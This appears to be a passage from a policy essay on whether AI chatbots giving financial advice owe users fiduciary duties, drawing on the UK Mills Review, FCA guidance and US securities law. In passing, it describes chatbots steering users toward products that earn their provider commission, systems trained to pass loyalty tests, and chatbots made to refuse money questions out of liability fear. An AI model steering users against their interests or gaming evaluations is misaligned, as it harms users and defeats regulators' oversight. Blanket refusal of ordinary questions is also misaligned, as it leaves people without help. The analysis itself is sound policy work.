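The main difficulty is that a provider may run the same software everywhere. If the Massachusetts rule led a broker to improve its app nationwide, customers in New Hampshire would benefit too, and a border comparison would show no effect. Researchers would need to know which version ran in each state and when. They could then compare advice before and after a change in the law, using unaffected providers as a control.

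For each case, they would also need to know what the client told the software, which products it could choose from, what it recommended, what the client bought and what the provider earned. They could then value each recommendation in advance, as the annuity researchers did. They would need data from many providers, because they could measure one program's advice very precisely from a million conversations and still learn little about how other companies respond to a duty.

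As a cheaper first test, an outsider could submit Ruth's case to a broker's software twice, changing only the state where she lives, and do the same for several hundred other clients. Different recommendations would suggest that the provider gives better advice where the law requires it. The test wouldn't show whether the duty had led other providers to close or raise their minimum balances. To find that out, researchers would have to survey people with small savings on both sides of the state border, including those without an adviser.

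## Chatbots that owe their users no fiduciary duty

People without an adviser can ask a chatbot whether to pay off their mortgage or save more for retirement. The company behind a general-purpose chatbot usually owes its users no fiduciary duty, even when the chatbot's answer reads like an adviser's. In the annuity study, brokers recommended better contracts where the law made them fiduciaries.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, asked Sheldon Mills, one of its senior officials, to study how AI might change personal finance by 2030. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) found that people already use chatbots for decisions that normally come with legal protection, and that many don't realise they lack it.

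### Who asks chatbots about money

Mills commissioned a survey of 5,026 UK adults. About two-thirds used AI, and 16 percent, equivalent to roughly 9 million people across the UK, used it for their finances, mostly to get information or suggestions. The table shows how this varied among people who had shopped for a product, taken one out or switched in the past year.

| Product | Share of adults who shopped or switched | Share of those who used AI |
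|---|---|---|
| Debt advice | 2% | 45% |
| Investments | 10% | 34% |
| Pensions | 5% | 29% |
| Savings accounts | 32% | 15% |
| Vehicle insurance | 37% | 8% |

Only about 100 people in the sample had looked for debt advice, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 35 to 55 percent. But people clearly use AI more for pensions and investments than for car insurance, and a mistake about a pension can cost far more.

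The survey also asked about tools that people could hand control to. Thirty-six percent said they would probably or definitely use an AI that reviewed their accounts and made recommendations. Thirty percent would use one that acted after asking permission each time, and 20 percent would use one that acted by itself within goals they had set. People's answers about a hypothetical product are a poor predictor of what they'll do, but even half of that 20 percent would be millions of people.

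About 26 percent trusted general-purpose chatbots for financial advice. Only around two in five people correctly identified how much protection they would have if they relied on one. Debt advisers told Mills they had to steer clients back to a safer plan after the clients got wrong information from a chatbot.

There is a good argument for not imposing a fiduciary duty on chatbots, though. Only 9 percent of UK adults receive regulated financial advice in a given year, and most of the others would have no adviser without a chatbot.

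### Where the Consumer Duty stops

Since July 2023, the FCA's Consumer Duty has required regulated firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. The FCA states in its guidance that the duty doesn't create a fiduciary relationship where none existed before. A bank that serves retail customers through a chatbot can therefore be subject to the Consumer Duty without owing them a fiduciary's loyalty.

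The Consumer Duty still covers much of what Feng and colleagues want to measure. Its rules on consumer understanding resemble their measure of risk communication. Firms must design products for the needs of particular customers, which requires some knowledge of what those customers want. Rules on price and value limit how much a firm can gain at its customers' expense.

None of this binds a company that the FCA doesn't regulate. A company needs FCA authorisation to carry on certain activities "by way of business", including giving investment advice. Regulated advice means a personal recommendation, so general information doesn't count. Hassans' *When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser* (2026), an article by a Gibraltar law firm, points out that a chatbot can move from information to advice within one conversation, by explaining what an ISA (a tax-free savings account) is, then setting out the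 user's options and, if she presses it, telling her what it would do in her position.

Mills describes five roles a person can have when using AI: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In the "consultant" role, the AI recommends and the person decides. Mills thinks the Consumer Duty still works well there, but that the boundary of regulation is already under pressure. So the Duty could work for a chatbot that recommends a pension if a regulated firm runs it, but it might not apply to the same recommendation from a general-purpose chatbot.

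The Duty is harder to apply when the AI acts and the person only watches. Suppose an agent moves a customer's savings 1,000 times a year, and each move costs her 10 pence more than it should. She loses £100 that year, but no single loss is big enough to notice. Her consent on the first day is weak evidence that she understood any of this.

Mills also outlines who might be liable when an agent chooses a product. If the agent belongs to a bank, the bank would probably be liable. If the customer sets up an independent agent, she may be responsible for its choice, and the product's provider only for carrying out that choice. Mills still thinks an independent agent might protect her best, because it could filter out manipulative prompts and compare the whole market. An auditor of incentive compatibility would prefer the independent agent to the bank's, but the customer might have nobody to claim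 against if something went wrong.

Mills recommended that the FCA review, within three to six months, how people use general chatbots for financial decisions and what harm results. The FCA could then change its guidance, ask the government to move the boundary of regulation, or change nothing. Mills also suggested that the FCA seek stronger powers, including direct use of a regime that lets the Treasury bring a single activity under regulation without requiring companies to get full authorisation.

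Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, challenges the FCA's published position that people who use general-purpose AI aren't receiving regulated advice. If that position is wrong, the FCA may not need new powers and could start by enforcing existing law.

### Disclaimers first

The FCA welcomed the review in July and credited its existing approach, including the Consumer Duty, with helping it keep pace with AI. In October its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs that the FCA wasn't asking for new powers yet. Rathi said the boundary around advice might eventually have to move, but that this was for society and Parliament to decide, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

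Six days later, the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, gave a fuller response in a speech. She said the FCA wanted to clarify where regulation currently ends instead of just regulating more, according to COVER's *AI blurring the line between regulated and unregulated financial advice*. The FCA is implementing six of Mills's seven priority recommendations and has called on AI providers to use "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers", as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains.

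A good disclaimer could help more people understand that they have no protection, which is worth doing. But it wouldn't protect them or give the provider a reason to improve the advice. The experiments on disclosed conflicts suggest that many people would read it and follow the recommendation anyway.

The FCA also published examples of good practice for the firms it does regulate. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, firms that use AI responsibly define what customers need before they build a product, test outcomes for different kinds of customer, control for bias and errors, tell customers about the AI's limits, and monitor results after launch. Good scores on intent elicitation and risk communication would help show that a firm follows these practices. The list doesn't cover how the firm makes money, although the Duty's rules on price and value bear on that. The examples create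 no new requirements. A firm that follows all of them is still responsible for what happens to its customers, so the FCA treats this kind of testing as evidence of compliance rather than a replacement for it.

In November the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out what it expects from firms, technology providers and social media platforms that launch AI agents. Calling a business a technology provider doesn't exempt it from authorisation if its agent gives financial advice or makes payments, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. A regulated firm stays responsible for an AI system it buys from someone else.

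That principle is sounder than relying on disclaimers because it depends on what the software does. By the same logic, a chatbot that tells a user which pension to choose shouldn't escape regulation by adding that it isn't giving advice.

The rules already seem to influence what companies offer. Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK in the same week. Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026) reports that the US version can use people's bank balances, investment holdings and mortgage details to give personal guidance, but the UK version can't. Meta wants to connect Muse to UK banks once it has talked to regulators and obtained any licences it needs. Until then, British users are safer from bad guidance but miss out on any that would have helped them.

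### Who counts as an adviser in the United States

The Investment Advisers Act covers only someone who "for compensation, engages in the business of advising others" about securities. A chatbot that helps with a budget or a mortgage isn't advising on securities. When it discusses shares or funds, its provider can still argue that users pay for a general tool, and that a company that never presents itself as an investment adviser isn't in that business.

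The argument is reasonable but not conclusive. In guidance from 1987, SEC staff interpreted "compensation" to include any economic benefit, even if the client pays no separate fee for the advice. They also thought that a company could be in the business of advising even if that wasn't its main activity, for instance if it gave specific advice more than rarely, and a popular chatbot may give such advice thousands of times a day.

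The Act also excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to Christopher Lowe, who kept publishing investment newsletters after the SEC had revoked his company's registration as an adviser. The Court reasoned that Congress was mainly concerned with personal advice, and that Lowe's readers all got the same newsletter. That reasoning supports excluding a chatbot that explains what an index fund is. It offers much weaker support if Ruth, the 58-year-old with the workplace pension, types in her age, balance and fees and the chatbot tells her to move the money. Chatbots are also getting more personal. Mills notes that OpenAI announced in May 2026 that US users could connect their financial accounts to ChatGPT.

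A registered adviser who uses the same model does owe clients a fiduciary duty. Suppose Ruth gets the same advice from the general chatbot and the adviser's version, which is to move her pension, and neither mentions the early-withdrawal penalty, which costs her $2,000. If the adviser passed on the answer without checking it, he has probably breached his duty of care, and the SEC can act against him for negligence even if someone else built the model. The chatbot's provider owes Ruth no fiduciary duty, although the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could still act if the company had deceived her, for example by calling its recommendations unbiased when it was selling them.

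Even against the adviser, Ruth would have to rely on state law or arbitration to recover her money. The Supreme Court held in *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979) that clients can use the Advisers Act to cancel an advisory contract and get back what they paid under it, but not to sue for damages.

The SEC has also asked whether an AI agent might itself need to register as an adviser. The Advisers Act defines a "person" as a human being or a company, and software is neither. The UK's Law Commission has likewise confirmed that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue them. Robo-advisers already solve this problem by having the company that runs the software register. That is harder when a user builds her own agent from a general model, because the developer may not know that the model is being used to manage a portfolio. Registering the agent itself wouldn't help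 her much, since it has no money to pay a fine.

### Consequences for breach

Andrew Lo argues that a fiduciary duty without consequences for breach has "no teeth". A human adviser who cheats clients can lose her licence and her savings, and may go to prison. A language model may write like a conscientious adviser, but it faces no comparable consequences when a client pays a penalty she could have avoided.

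If Lo is right, high scores can't replace liability. A score records how a system behaved in a test. It doesn't give anyone a reason to keep the system that way, so a provider could pass and then release a more profitable version a month later.

The consequences have to fall on a company or its managers. The UK's Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals in regulated firms answerable for the areas they run. Mills thinks this could stop firms from treating penalties as just another cost, and considers the regime robust as long as people still make the decisions. It gets harder to apply when the AI acts alone, because a manager may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control. It doesn't apply to the head of a chatbot company outside the FCA's remit.

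The main drawback of Lo's position is that frightened companies may stop their chatbots from answering questions about money. Hassans predicts that regulating every general-purpose model would probably make them refuse such questions. People who could never afford an adviser would lose the most.

Liability is also a weak deterrent when users don't know they have lost anything. Suppose a provider earns $200 by steering a user to a product that leaves her $500 worse off, and must repay the $500 to anyone who proves the loss. Steering remains profitable as long as fewer than 40 percent of users prove their loss. If only 5 percent do, the provider would have to pay each of them $4,000 to wipe out its gain.

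Measurement could help most where chatbots owe their users no fiduciary duty. An auditor who tests a chatbot on the same clients with and without a commission can find steering that no single user would notice. A regulator could then penalise the company for every affected user, including those who never complained.

### Building the duty into the model

Lo and Jillian Ross have also proposed a research agenda for turning fiduciary standards into something that AI systems can follow, through "normative frameworks, compliance modules, and regulatory co-design". The agenda appears in the abstract of their paper *My Co-Pilot, My Friend*, which Legal Theory Blog reprints in *Lo & Ross on Large Language Models and Fiduciary Duty* (2026).

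A normative framework would state what care and loyalty require of a model. It might, for example, require an adviser to compare a client's old and new pension plans before recommending a move. A compliance module could be a separate program that checks each answer against such requirements before the client sees it. In regulatory co-design, the regulator would help develop these standards and tests instead of waiting for a case to reach court.

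This approach is attractive mainly because it could prevent harm, whereas lawsuits come years after bad advice and no court could examine millions of conversations. Prevention would probably require more than a sentence in the prompt, since telling models to act as fiduciaries barely changed their advice in Bakshi and colleagues' audit.

Prevention will be imperfect. Imagine that 100,000 people ask a model about moving a pension, that it drafts bad advice for 5,000 of them, and that a compliance module catches 80 percent of the bad answers. That is a big improvement, but 1,000 people still get bad advice. If each loses $2,000, the total loss is $2 million, and the module's catch rate doesn't determine who has to bear it.

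The FCA already does something like co-design by letting firms test AI systems with it through its AI Lab. Mills wants the lab to evaluate models independently so that the FCA needn't rely on the companies' own assessments. Lo and Ross's agenda would give such a lab better standards to test against. But a regulator that helped write a test may hesitate to punish a company that passed it.

A regulator might go further and promise that companies which pass won't be liable. Say that 20 percent of advice systems are disloyal, that 95 percent of the loyal ones pass the test, and that half of the disloyal ones do. Among the systems that pass,

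share disloyal = 0.2 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 12 percent

The test is informative, because it lowers the share of disloyal systems from 20 percent to 12 percent among those that pass. But the promise would still protect one disloyal system for every seven or eight loyal ones, and companies would start training their systems to pass the test.

Scores would work better as a condition of entry. Hassans asks whether a regulator could grant permission for only certain products or customers, then widen it as the evidence builds. A system might start with savings accounts and get permission to discuss pensions only after it has handled a few hundred test cases like Ruth's. In Investment International's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, Greg Davies of the behavioural-finance firm Oxford Risk says that firms will need "auditable suitability logic"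 as AI starts to act for clients. A regulator could also require that before granting permission. The provider would still be liable afterwards.

### Putting the duty on the provider

Proposals for "digital fiduciaries" base the duty on the user's dependence on the company, which may be a better starting point than registration. Under these proposals, a company that invites people to confide in its assistant, and understands the assistant far better than they do, should owe them care and loyalty whatever it calls itself. Such a duty could cover debts, insurance and savings as well as securities. It would also fit users' experience, since they can't tell from an answer which laws apply to the company that produced it.

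Other proposals focus on design. In *AI Loyalty* (2020), Anthony Aguirre and colleagues argue that developers should make loyalty to the user an explicit design goal, minimise conflicts of interest and make any remaining ones visible. *Designing Loyalty*, the brief that criticised the secrecy around Amazon's shopping assistant, also treats loyalty as something developers have to design.

A legal duty of loyal design would make the three measures more useful than any of the other proposals would. If the law forbids an assistant from favouring its provider, a test showing that the provider's commission changes the advice comes close to proving a breach. A test that finds no such effect proves much less, because it can miss a bias in the product menu or in the choice of which version to release. A court would still need the company's internal records, and someone would still have to compensate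 users.

Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known case against imposing fiduciary duties on online platforms in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They were responding to Jack Balkin, a law professor who had proposed that platforms should owe users such duties over their personal data, much as doctors and lawyers owe them to patients and clients.

Khan and Pozen reply that the directors of a US company already owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. A doctor can usually prosper by treating patients well, but a platform funded by advertising earns more when users spend more time on it and reveal more about themselves. Loyalty to users would therefore threaten its main source of income, and Khan and Pozen doubt that directors could serve both users and shareholders. They also worry that a vague promise of loyalty would make the platforms look trustworthy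 and weaken support for stronger measures, such as limits on their business models or size.

Balkin answered in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors' duties to shareholders operate within the law. A company can't dump poison in a river just because it would be profitable, and if a statute required loyalty to users, directors would have to obey that too. I think this answers the strictly legal objection, provided the statute clearly puts users first.

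In finance, companies with shareholders can also owe clients a fiduciary duty. Charles Schwab's robo-adviser owes its clients this duty, as do the investment advisers that many other listed companies own. The brokers and insurers in the annuity study also wanted to make money, but clients still got better contracts where the duty applied.

Some AI companies have loosened their duty to shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI reorganised its business as one in October 2025. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit. That gives them more freedom to put users first but doesn't require them to.

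These replies don't answer Khan and Pozen's economic objection. Schwab's fiduciary duty didn't stop it from misleading clients about cash. A company that funded its chatbot with advertising would face a similar temptation whenever a user asked about money. It would comply where a breach was likely to be expensive, and might do no more than that. Good scores would be an especially doubtful substitute for liability here, because the company could advertise them while its income still depended on the products it was supposed to judge impartially.

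Khan and Pozen would rather change the business model, as UK regulators have done for human advisers. Since the end of 2012, the UK has banned financial advisers from taking commission from product providers for new advice on retail investments, so clients pay them directly. The ban removes a large conflict of interest without anyone having to measure loyalty, though it doesn't make advisers competent. It also doesn't bind chatbot companies that the FCA doesn't regulate.
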